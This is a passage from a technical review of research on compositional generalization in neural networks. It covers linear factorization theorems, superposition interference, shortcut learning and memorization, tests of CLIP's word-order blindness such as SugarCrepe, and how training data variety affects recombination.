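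A kernel model can represent this rule by adding one term for the combination of context and first feature to another for the combination of context and second feature. Training includes all of these context-feature combinations. But the hardest test withholds every input whose first feature is in category 2 and whose second feature is in category 1, which removes 9 of the 36 feature pairs in each context. Of the 27 pairs left, 18 have category 1 as the correct answer in context 1, and 18 have category 2 as the correct answer in context 2.

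A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training answers right from the context alone and memorize the rest. This shortcut is always wrong on the withheld inputs. In context 1, for example, it gives category 1, but the first feature of every withheld input is in category 2.

Each kernel model got either all the withheld inputs right or none. Those that failed put much more weight on the context and on whole combinations. Success depended on the network's depth and activation function. When training left out only 4 feature pairs per context, the shortcut fitted just 18 of the remaining 32, and a much wider range of models succeeded. Image networks followed the same pattern, scoring worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the easier ones.

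Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small design choices could explain why studies disagree about the value of disentangled representations. Two networks may separate the factors equally well, while only one also encodes the pairs that a task needs.

Real representations rarely satisfy the theory's assumption about similarity exactly, so Lippl and Stachenfeld also sampled representations at random. Individual models often departed from the additive form, but their average did not. The models still performed at chance on transitive equivalence. For deep networks, the theory predicts the direction of errors but gives no bound on their size.

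### Three requirements for the readout

Uselis and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. They suppose that a system does name every factor correctly in new combinations, and ask what its encoder must then be like. Their system has a fixed encoder and a linear readout, which an experimenter can retrain on different sets of combinations. They set three requirements:

1. **Divisibility.** The readout must be able to give every combination of values as an answer.
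2. **Transferability.** After training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout must name every value correctly in all combinations.
3. **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to the values of any given input.

The main theorem covers factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. The training set can be either any selection of one more than half of all combinations, or an anchor combination plus the combinations that differ from it in exactly one factor.

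Under these conditions, the three requirements force the representation to have two properties. The first is linear factorization, meaning that the representation of a combination is a sum of one vector per value, such as

z(blue cube) = u(blue) + u(cube).

The second is orthogonality across factors. The change from red to blue must be at right angles to the change from cube to sphere.

A small example shows why the angle matters. With two factors of two values, both kinds of training set consist of any three of the four combinations. Suppose two encoders place the objects at these points in a plane:

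| Encoder | red cube | blue cube | red sphere | blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right-angled | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| slanted | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (5, 2) |

Both encoders factorize linearly, because within each encoder, changing red to blue always adds (3, 0) and changing cube to sphere always adds a second fixed vector. Gradient descent with this loss tends toward the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. For the right-angled encoder, the color boundary is always the vertical line at 1.5, whichever object is missing from training.

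For the slanted encoder, the result depends on which object is left out of training. If the blue sphere is left out, the readout still classifies its color correctly. If the blue cube is left out, the closest red and blue examples are the two spheres, so the boundary is the vertical line at 3.5. The blue cube lies at 3, on the red side, so the readout classifies it as red.

With a milder slant, where changing a cube to a sphere adds (0.5, 2), the readout classifies both factors correctly whichever object is missing. But the color boundary still differs between training sets, so this encoder meets the transferability requirement and violates only stability.

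### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses the training sets built around an anchor. In each set, one example differs in color from all the others, so it must lie at the edge of the gap between red and blue. Stability requires the color boundary to be the same for every anchor. Since every combination is the only example of its color in some anchor's set, every combination must lie at the edge of the gap on its color's side. Changing the shape therefore never changes the color score.

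From this, Uselis and colleagues show that a change of color always shifts the representation by the same vector, at right angles to the color boundary. A change of shape doesn't affect the color score, so it must shift the representation parallel to that boundary, and therefore at right angles to the color shift.

The converse also holds in the same setting. If a representation is linear and orthogonal, the closest red and blue points differ only in color, because a difference in any other factor adds to the distance. A training set with one more than half of the combinations must contain such a pair. With three two-valued factors, for example, the eight combinations form four pairs that differ only in color, so any five combinations include both members of at least one pair. The readout then finds the correct boundary from that pair.

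Uselis and colleagues also prove that k factors require at least k dimensions. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued factors have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. The number of values per factor does not affect this minimum. Ten factors with ten values each could fit into ten dimensions, leaving little more than one direction per factor. An idealized readout that gives one fixed score to every correct value and another to every incorrect value would need 1 + 10 × 9 = 91 dimensions.

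### How much depends on the assumptions?

Stability is the most demanding of the assumptions. Without it, a linear readout can classify every combination correctly even when the representation is far from a sum of parts. Uselis and colleagues construct such cases, in which some examples lie almost on a decision boundary. They call exact stability an idealization and leave approximate versions to future work. A network can therefore recognize an unseen blue cube without having orthogonal factors, as the mildly slanted encoder above does.

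A second limitation is that the theorem assumes a fixed encoder. Developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset. The theorem describes which encoders would allow a readout to generalize, but not whether training on a limited set of combinations will produce one. Training may fail to do so, as it did with Montero and colleagues' encoders, which moved squares on the right toward familiar combinations.

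The assumption of a linear readout is less restrictive than it sounds. If a network ends in several nonlinear layers, all but the last can count as part of the encoder. The result then constrains the input to the last layer but does little to constrain earlier layers. The restriction to two values per factor matters more, because Uselis and colleagues extend the linear and orthogonal form to factors with many values when they measure real models, without proving that it is necessary for such factors.

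The theorem also covers only the task of naming factors, and the best representation for naming can be unsuitable for other tasks. If a representation is purely a sum of parts, every score from a linear readout is also a sum of parts. Such a readout cannot solve Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, even on the training data, because the task depends on pairs of a context and a feature. A representation that encodes pairs makes the task solvable but also allows a memorization leak.

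### How linear are pretrained image models?

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely existing encoders match the predicted form. They tested CLIP and SigLIP models, and also DINO models, which learn without captions. The images came from dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a set of rendered animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures.

To find the vector for a value such as "blue", they averaged the representations of all pictures with that value. They then added up the vectors for each picture's values and calculated how much of the variation in the representations these sums explained. This score is 1 when the sums reproduce the representations exactly. Before scoring, they kept only the directions that linear readouts use and rescaled them so one dominant direction could not inflate the result.

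The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and beat the random baseline, which scored between 0.12 and 0.42, on every dataset. But a large part of their structure was not a sum of parts. This part was spread over many directions, with no simple pattern that the method had obviously missed.

The models came closer to orthogonality. The average cosine between changes in different factors, ignoring sign, was about 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 is a right angle. For a network with random weights, it was 0.32.

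Uselis and colleagues related this structure to performance by training linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and testing them on others. Models with higher linearity scores were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three datasets. The relationship held when the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where most models were near the maximum.

This is good evidence that linearity is a useful diagnostic, but weaker evidence that it causes success. The models differed in size, architecture and training data, any of which could improve both linearity and accuracy. The combinations were new to the readout but not necessarily to the encoder, because the experiment did not control the encoder's pretraining. Accuracy was averaged over factors, so a high score can hide frequent errors on whole pictures. A model that named each of six factors correctly 95% of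 the time, with independent errors, would get all six right in about 74% of pictures.

### Homomorphism error

In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to predict a model's errors on language tasks from its internal representations. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, use the algebraic idea of a homomorphism, which is a mapping that preserves an operation. For example, doubling preserves addition because doubling 3 + 4 gives the same result as adding the doubles of 3 and 4.

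If a network represents language in this way, a single operation should convert its vector for "jump" into its vector for "jump twice", and the same operation should work for "walk" and "look". An and Du train a small probe to learn this operation. The homomorphism error is the average squared distance between the probe's prediction and the target vector, so a low error should indicate that the network combines the parts of a phrase consistently.

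In small transformers trained on commands similar to SCAN's, inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands raised the homomorphism error for words such as "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012, while accuracy on new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. Across these noise levels, a curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Varying the number of layers from one to ten had almost no effect on either measure.

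An and Du then added the homomorphism error to the training objective, so that gradient descent reduced it directly. Accuracy on new commands improved (p = 0.023, compared across five random seeds).

The measure has a serious problem, however. An and Du define the target vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". In the training experiment, the probe receives both as input. A probe that averaged them would have zero error in any network, whether or not the network composed anything. The remaining error may therefore depend on how well the probe learns or on the scale of the vectors, and penalizing it could help for reasons unrelated to composition.

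The test is also much narrower than the title suggests. The noise experiment used commands with 2 actions for training and commands with 5 to 12 for testing, so it tested new combinations and much greater length together.

### Adversarial Concept Search

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict errors without running the model on the combined input. They start from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This is consistent with the minimum of k dimensions for k factors, because that bound applies when every factor is present in every input, whereas superposition relies on most features being absent most of the time.

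In principle, overlap need not cause errors. If only a few features are active at once and there is no noise, an ideal decoder can recover them exactly. Lu and colleagues argue that real networks decode imperfectly, so that features with similar directions interfere with one another. They estimate a direction for each feature involved in a task and calculate

interference = the largest value, over features i, of (1/n) × sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over the other features j,

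where n is the number of features and aᵢ is the direction of feature i. With two features, this is half the absolute cosine between them. Features at right angles score 0, while two features with a cosine of 0.6 score 0.3.

Commands whose words had higher interference were harder for small transformers trained on SCAN. Ranking commands by interference predicted their difficulty better than chance in every model whose accuracy was neither very low nor almost perfect. In checks, neither command length nor how often words occurred together explained the result.

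The researchers then tested language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One task used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so a wrong answer indicated a failure to combine them. They took one direction from "author of *1984*" and another from "birth year of George Orwell", and measured the interference between the two. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. They calculated this correlation across groups of questions with similar interference, so it overstates how well interference predicts whether the model will answer a single question correctly.

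Another task tested whether models could recall facts in different languages. The parts were the fact, represented by the English question, and the target language, represented by a set of directions from ordinary text in that language. Higher interference predicted more errors in every language for two Llama models, and in every language except Chinese for Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's bilingual training lets it store facts directly in Chinese, in which case it would not need to combine a fact with a language.

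Unlike homomorphism error, interference can be computed without representations of combined expressions, so a developer could use it to decide which facts to translate and test first. The method still needs some combined examples to choose a layer, because the researchers used a validation sample to select the one from which they took the directions. They did not change the angles inside a model to see whether its errors changed, so interference might accompany failures without causing them. They have not tested the method on reasoning models, where interference could build up over many steps.

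## When is apparent composition memorization or a shortcut?

A correct answer on an unseen combination does not prove that a network combined the parts. The network may have memorized pieces of the computation, or it may use a shortcut, a rule that works on the available data for reasons unconnected with the intended computation. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for both in language models. They drew each problem as a graph, with arrows leading from each number to the results computed from it. The graph for 7 × 49 contains these steps:

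1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 gives 34.
3. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343.

"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two adjacent numbers. As the graph of steps needed to solve a problem grew, the models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right.

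Those models are long out of date, so their scores matter less now than the attempts to explain them. To rule out lack of practice as the cause of failure, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every intermediate step. Because larger problems are also longer, this test can't separate difficulty with recombination from difficulty with length.

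The more direct evidence of memorization came from the problems that models solved. For each result in a graph, the researchers counted how often the full chain of calculations leading to it, with the same numbers, had occurred in training. In multiplication and the list task, these chains were much more common in training for problems the models solved correctly than for those they got wrong. This is a correlation, and common chains may also be easier. But errors in the written steps also suggested memorization. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a setting absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the steps.

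Some parts of an answer also need little computation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models learned these patterns and often got the first and last digits right when the whole product was wrong.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors must accumulate. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, and a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer by luck, the chance of success is about (1 − ε)^n. With 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time. But the result depends heavily on ε, and with 99.99% accuracy per step, the figure rises to 99%. The argument also assumes that errors persist, which doesn't fit a model that checks its work.

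### What a network can infer by swapping fragments

"Pattern matching" is a common explanation for such results, but it is hard to test without a definition. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, supply one. In this table, A, B and C are fragments of an input, p, q and r are the contexts that complete it, and the numbers are the answers in the training data:

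| Fragment | with p | with q | with r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | not in training |
| B | 7 | **?** | not in training |
| C | not in training | **?** | 5 |

A and B gave the same answer with p. If a learner treats them as interchangeable, it can infer that B with q gives 3, because A with q does. It can infer nothing about C with q, because C shared no context with A or B.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give the same answer in all of them. A training set's coverage is every input that a learner can reach from a training example by repeatedly swapping functionally equivalent fragments. Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can calculate it before training a network.

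The number k matters because a single match can be a coincidence. If fragments lead to random answers from a set of 50, two fragments that are not equivalent will still agree in about one context in 50.

The experiments used a two-step task with the same structure as a two-fact question, such as what year a book's author was born. The first function combined two tokens into a hidden result, and the second combined that result with a third token. Both functions were random tables, which removed regularities such as "the order of the inputs does not matter" and left swapping as the main way to generalize.

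With 50 different tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to put every ordinary test item inside the coverage for k = 1, but a small transformer needed more evidence than that. When trained on 10,000 examples, it quickly learned the test items supported by many shared contexts, while its accuracy on those supported by few improved late or not at all. It began to answer all of them correctly at around 20,000 examples.

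Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed near 1 in 50, the level of guessing, however long training lasted. No learner could have done better, because those test items required an entry from a random table that had never occurred in training. The result mainly confirms that the experiment offered no other way to find the answer.

Chang and colleagues also found that fragments with the same hidden result had similar representations inside the transformer, and that the similarity was stronger when the fragments shared more contexts. They intervened on these representations and confirmed that the transformer used them to produce its answers.

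### How much data this takes

Let n be the number of different tokens. Chang and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to swapping can master the two-step task once the number of training examples reaches roughly

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

apart from logarithmic factors. For k of 2 or more, they also prove that a smaller training set will very probably be insufficient for some two-step tasks. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, rises to 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as the learner demands more evidence. At 2.25, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the necessary data by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

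The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the prediction for k = 2. It was 2.58 for a task with three steps in a row, which the theorem does not cover. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights did not change the exponents. The exponent for Mamba, a type of network without a transformer's attention, was also within the predicted range on the two-step task.

So even a larger network still needed increasing amounts of data when it could generalize only by swapping. Real tasks usually allow other ways to generalize, and Chang and colleagues name two: a learner can use a general property of a function, such as a + b = b + a, or reuse one function at several steps. Their random tables had no such properties, and each step had its own table. The theorem therefore limits generalization by swapping but leaves open how far networks can get in the other ways.

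### When an input is needed twice

Swapping fragments that give the same intermediate result can still change the correct answer if part of the input affects the answer both through that result and directly. Suppose the first step adds two numbers and the second step multiplies their sum by the second number. The fragments (3, 5) and (4, 4) both give 8 in the first step, but the final answers are 8 × 5 = 40 and 8 × 4 = 32.

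Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, and they tested it by making the second token an input to both steps. The transformer did not fully learn the task under the usual training schedule, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations in training, and a model with 1.5 billion weights did not do much better. Accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but the network still had a separate representation for each pairing of an intermediate result with the second token, rather than a single one for each result.

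The comparison with the ordinary two-step task is not quite fair, because the second function now has three inputs and its table is 50 times as large. Each entry therefore occurs in fewer training examples, which would by itself make learning harder.

Training the network to write out the intermediate result fixed one problem but only eased the other. On the three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and data requirements then scaled at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps, since a long computation had in effect become a series of single steps. With path ambiguity, writing out the steps improved accuracy but still left some errors, and the representations still depended partly on the second token. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason language models struggle with planning, where a program must often return to an earlier choice, but they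 did not test planning directly.

### Different sequences that compute the same thing

Chang and colleagues keep the task fixed and vary the data. A test can also combine the functions themselves in new ways, which allows a different shortcut. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that two sequences of functions may look different but compute the same thing.

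A task might use three operations on a string: keep only the vowels, find the most frequent letter, and sort the letters alphabetically. Applied to "banana" in this order, they give "aaa", then "a", then "a". Finding the most frequent letter, then sorting, then keeping the vowels also gives "a". The two sequences give the same result whenever the most frequent letter in the string is a vowel. If one sequence is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a network can answer by treating the test sequence as the training one, without carrying out the test sequence's steps.

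Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. They trained small transformers to give either direct answers or step-by-step answers, then tested them on unseen sequences of the same length. One set of functions consisted of six string operations like those above. The other consisted of six random letter substitutions, in which every letter always becomes a particular other letter, and different sequences almost never compute the same thing. The researchers could add equivalents to either set by including a function that does nothing, since moving it around does not change the result. Direct answers depended strongly on these choices:

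| Functions | With a do-nothing function | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| string operations | nearly perfect | substantial accuracy, especially on longer sequences |
| letter substitutions | nearly perfect | 0% |

Where direct answers succeeded, accuracy was between 70% and 100%. In the last cell, accuracy was zero for every length from two to six functions. For sequences of six, training included 576 of the 720 possible orders, and the networks had learned to apply those orders to new strings. A lack of processing steps inside the network does not explain the failure well, because the networks also failed with only two functions, and a network with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern.

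To isolate the cause, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences of string operations that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 0.4% when none did, 10.0% when half did and 78.2% when all did. They found that accuracy also depended on this share in Gemma 3, a pretrained language model with a billion weights.

The definition of equivalence behind these figures is very broad, though, because two sequences had to give the same output for just 1% of strings. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, accuracy was 84% with supposedly no shared equivalents, which they attribute to weaker equivalents that the stricter definition missed. With the broad definition, the sequences fell into only 14 groups, some with characteristic endings, so withholding a whole group could also withhold a particular kind of ending. The letter substitutions are cleaner evidence, because the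 researchers divided those sequences at random and the networks still scored zero.

A network that exploits equivalents does generalize in a limited way, because it has to assign an unfamiliar sequence to the right known function. But it cannot produce a function that is new as a whole. Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose that a test combination should count as unseen only if it computes something that no training combination does. Many existing tests require only that the sequence be new.

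### Functions in unfamiliar places

Besides missing equivalents, poor module coverage can also cause failure. Pruthi and colleagues varied this coverage, which is how closely the positions and neighbors of each function in training match those in the test. A network may have learned a function without ever being trained on it in first position, just as a word may occur only as an object in training and then appear as a subject in the test.

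For each position, they measured the mismatch as

sum of (test share) × ln(test share ÷ training share)

over all functions. It is 0 when the shares are the same. Suppose two functions are equally common in first place in the test, but one of them fills that place in 90% of the training sequences. The mismatch is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If a function that the test puts in first place never occurs there in training, the mismatch is infinite.

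As this measure rose, accuracy fell for both direct and step-by-step answers. Step-by-step models were almost perfect on random splits of sequences with the same length but became unreliable when the test sequences were much longer or shorter than those in training. Changing the length also changed where each function tended to occur.

Equivalents also caused trouble for step-by-step models. On the string operations, these models sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate results followed by the correct answer, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had done in multiplication. On the letter substitutions, which had no equivalents, every correct answer came with correct steps. A test that scores only the final answer can therefore overestimate how well a model follows the steps.

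### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several solutions each. The task is to predict what a program will output for a given input. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and trained Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. The training data included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine problems, and its total size stayed the same.

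Accuracy on held-out solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it did not. The effect persisted when the programs' names were replaced with random strings, so the model had not simply learned to associate a name with an output. Accuracy on a few problems improved even without related solutions in training.

This experiment is less controlled than the ones with strings, because two solutions to a problem can share lines of code as well as a purpose. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain. Still, the experiment shows that a new program is not necessarily a new task for a model trained on other programs for the same problem.

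### Captions without word order and tests without pictures

Models that connect pictures with text have a version of this problem too. CLIP learns by matching a batch of pictures with their captions. A batch that contains "the horse is eating the grass" will rarely also contain "the grass is eating the horse", so CLIP can usually find the right picture from the words alone, without using their order. This resembles the shortcut bias of kernel models, in which part of the input predicts most of the training answers.

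Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that a model could score well on standard tests of matching captions with pictures without knowing what was next to what, or who was doing what. When they shuffled the words in every caption, most models became only slightly worse at matching. The same happened when they cut each picture into pieces and rearranged them.

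The researchers then built a test called ARO, in which a model must choose which of two captions with the same words matches an image. One part uses pairs such as "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, while another model, BLIP, reached 88%. On relations between objects, most models scored near or below chance. For a picture of a horse eating grass, BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

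As a remedy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added captions with rearranged words to the training batches as wrong answers, and scores on their test rose markedly. But *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in several tests of this kind, including theirs. Programs had produced the wrong captions by replacing or moving words, so they were often ungrammatical or absurd. A model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. Hsieh and colleagues tried two text-only models, one that judges plausibility and one that judges grammar. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, at least one of them did better than the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

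Their replacement test, also called SugarCrepe, uses wrong captions that ChatGPT wrote to be fluent and sensible. People removed any that happened to describe the picture correctly. The researchers then selected examples so that the wrong caption was the more plausible or grammatical one as often as the right caption was. This brought the two text-only models down to 50%. The table compares the old and new kinds of test on captions in which two parts have traded places:

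| | Older style of test | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ordinary further training | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| CLIP with swapped captions as wrong answers | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| people | 100% | 99.5% |

Training on swapped captions raised scores by almost 26 points on the older test but only about 5 on SugarCrepe. Most of the apparent progress came from learning to recognize the artificial captions.

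*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) places the problem in the comparison between pictures and text, not within either one alone. Models that process a picture and a text together avoid that bottleneck and now do much better. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked six openly available models of this kind, with 2 to 11 billion weights, to choose between the two captions. Their average accuracy on SugarCrepe ranged from 85.0% to 94.5%. Versions of such models that developers had retrained to produce separate vectors for pictures and text, as CLIP does, scored 66.7% to 83.0%.

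Kim and colleagues found another shortcut by asking each question twice, with the captions in opposite order. LLaVA-1.6 was right 95.6% of the time when the correct caption came first but 74.3% when it came second, so it favored the first option. The newer models were more balanced. A high score on SugarCrepe still does not rule out every shortcut. Its designers balanced the captions against two text-only models from 2023 or earlier, and a stronger language model might be able to distinguish captions written by people from those written by ChatGPT. Running the newer models without the pictures would test this.

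### Learning a rule and remembering its exceptions

Memorization is sometimes necessary. English speakers need a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but they also have to remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study when one network can do both in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*.

In this model, each input is a long list of random numbers and each answer is +1 or −1. For most training examples, the answer follows a hidden linear rule. For the remaining fraction ε, called facts, the answer is random. The learner is not told which examples are facts. It must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce the training answer for every fact.

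A linear model cannot both follow the rule and fit the facts well. If it has exactly the right weights for the rule, it gets only half of the facts right, because their answers have nothing to do with the rule. Adjusting the weights to fit the facts moves the weights away from the values the rule requires.

Kernel models can escape this conflict. For these inputs, Farné and colleagues show that a wide class of kernels behaves like

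similarity = Aρ + Bρ²,

where ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. The first term lets the model learn the linear rule. The second is very small for unrelated inputs, since squaring a number like 0.01 gives 0.0001, but it equals B when an input is compared with itself. It therefore allows the model to store an individual answer with little effect on others.

The balance between the two terms decides the outcome. If training minimizes squared error, the best ratio is

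B/A = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This gives 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. At this ratio, the model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. With a smaller B, it can learn the rule that well only by failing to recall some facts. With a larger B, it still recalls the facts but learns the rule less accurately. The memorization leak comes from a similar imbalance, between whole combinations and their parts.

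Even the best kernel learns the rule more slowly when it must also store facts. Its error on the rule falls in proportion to 1/√(number of training examples), whereas an ideal learner's would fall in proportion to 1/(number of training examples). Quadrupling the data therefore halves the kernel's error but would cut the ideal learner's to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own representation could reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

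The researchers tested such networks on photographs. The rule to learn was to answer +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the facts to memorize were 1,228 pictures of cars with random answers. They trained a network, froze its representation and fitted new linear readouts to it. With a random, untrained representation, the readout that best separated cats from dogs gave wrong answers for many of the cars. With the representation from a trained four-layer network, the best readout for cats and dogs also gave the memorized answer for every car.

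However, this task was easier than learning English verbs. Every fact was about a car and the rule applied only to cats and dogs, so no fact contradicted the rule. "Go" is an exception to the past-tense rule, so a network learning English verbs has to memorize "went" and still be able to form the past tense of a verb it has never encountered.

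## How much does more, or more varied, training data help?

When a network memorizes its training set or finds a shortcut, the usual remedy is more data. On the grid of shapes and colors, an experimenter can add another thousand pictures of red cubes, which leaves the training support unchanged, or enlarge the support by filling an empty cell with the first blue cubes or extending the grid with a new color.

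Collecting more pictures from the web does not reliably supply the missing combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted the adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found most of the possible pairs missing. Plausible phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never.

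### More pictures or more combinations

To separate the effects, Uselis and colleagues used grids with two factors of n values each, in which every value occurs in exactly k training combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

| | red | blue | green | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube | train | test | test | train |
| sphere | train | train | test | test |
| cylinder | test | train | train | test |
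| cone | test | test | train | train |

They trained ResNet-50 to name both factors on five datasets. They made the conditions favorable, for instance by keeping the version of each network that scored best on the test itself. Even so, with n = 3 and k = 2, networks that were almost perfect on familiar combinations lost 27% to 95% of their accuracy on unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell much less, by 3% to 17%.

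Part of the low accuracy may come from the experiment's design. When each color appears with only two of three shapes in training, a network can learn to use the color to rule out the third shape. This helps on every training picture, but the test pictures all show the missing combinations, so accuracy can fall below chance.

More pictures of the same combinations did not help. When Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training set, up to 30,000 pictures on two datasets and 120,000 on two others, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This was a harsh test, though. With k = 1, each color appeared with only one shape, so the network could not learn to tell color from shape however many pictures it saw.

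More combinations did help. With the number of values fixed, accuracy on unseen combinations rose with k:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | about chance | factors hard to read out |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% | factors readable, but not yet a sum of parts |
| over 75% | above 90% on most datasets | close to a sum of parts |

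"Readable" means that a new readout could identify the factors when trained on all combinations, including the test ones. So the information was present well before the network could use it on unseen combinations.

Accuracy also rose when the researchers added values to each factor and withheld only one combination per value. But each value then also appeared in more training combinations, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra values.

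### When two combinations per value are enough

A network that needs three-quarters of the grid has not gained much from recombination. Yet Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value can be enough, provided that the encoder already has linear factorization, so that each representation is a sum of parts. The vector for an unseen combination then follows from familiar ones:

blue cube = red cube + blue sphere − red sphere

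The right-hand side expands to (red + cube) + (blue + sphere) − (red + sphere), and everything cancels except blue + cube. All three of these combinations are training cells in the grid above. A linear readout computes weighted sums, so its scores for these three cells determine its score for the blue cube. If it has learned the correct scores for them, its score for the blue cube is also correct.

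Larger grids may need longer chains of additions and subtractions, but the same principle applies as long as the training cells connect. If red and blue occurred only with cubes and spheres, and green and yellow only with cylinders and cones, each color and shape would still appear in two combinations, but no chain would lead to a green cube. The staggered pattern in the grid avoids this problem.

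The proof also assumes that the vectors for different values are independent enough to span 2n − 1 dimensions, which can fail when a factor has many values. The larger assumption is that the encoder follows the same sum for combinations it has never encountered. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch came close to this only after training on most of the grid. The two results therefore concern different stages: a good encoder makes the readout's task cheap, but producing that encoder took a lot of variety. (The team's 2026 theorem addresses the reverse question of when linear structure is necessary.)

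Pretraining might supply such an encoder. Uselis and colleagues took representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and two other pretrained models, and estimated a vector for each factor value from two combinations containing it. In every dataset, the best model reached over 90% accuracy on at least one factor in unseen combinations. CLIP was strongest on color and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was close to perfect on everything.

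### Ordinary networks that succeed with scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Their tasks are functions that turn 16 numbers into 16 others. Each task mixes a few modules from a shared set, as in Schug and colleagues' earlier work on hypernetworks. The learner, however, is an ordinary network without modules that receives the 16 numbers and a description of the task.

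With 16 modules and up to three per task, there are 696 possible selections, and tasks can mix the selected modules in different strengths. The researchers withheld some tasks from training and tested the network on those. The network did better on these with more training tasks, and the number it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, even though they can also memorize more.

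Redhardt and colleagues offer a reason why larger networks need not memorize. They prove that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960. A network that stored each combination separately would have to grow almost ninefold, while one that stored the modules would need to grow at most about twofold. The proof shows that the smaller network exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

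The choice of training tasks mattered as much as their number:

- When one module was missing from training, the network failed on tasks that needed it.
- When the modules formed two groups that never mixed in training, it generalized poorly to tasks that mixed them.
- When a few modules appeared much more often than others, it still succeeded.
- When a few modules appeared in hardly any tasks, its accuracy dropped noticeably.

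So an uneven training set is not harmful in itself. The problem is a part that occurs in too few combinations.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

The titles conflict more than the findings do, mainly because the two teams use "scaling data" for different things:

| | Uselis and colleagues | Redhardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Scaling data" means | more pictures of the same combinations | more distinct tasks |
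| The network receives | a picture, from which it must extract the factors | numbers and a full description of the task |
| Variety needed for success | over 75% of a small grid | a number of tasks that grows more slowly than the total |
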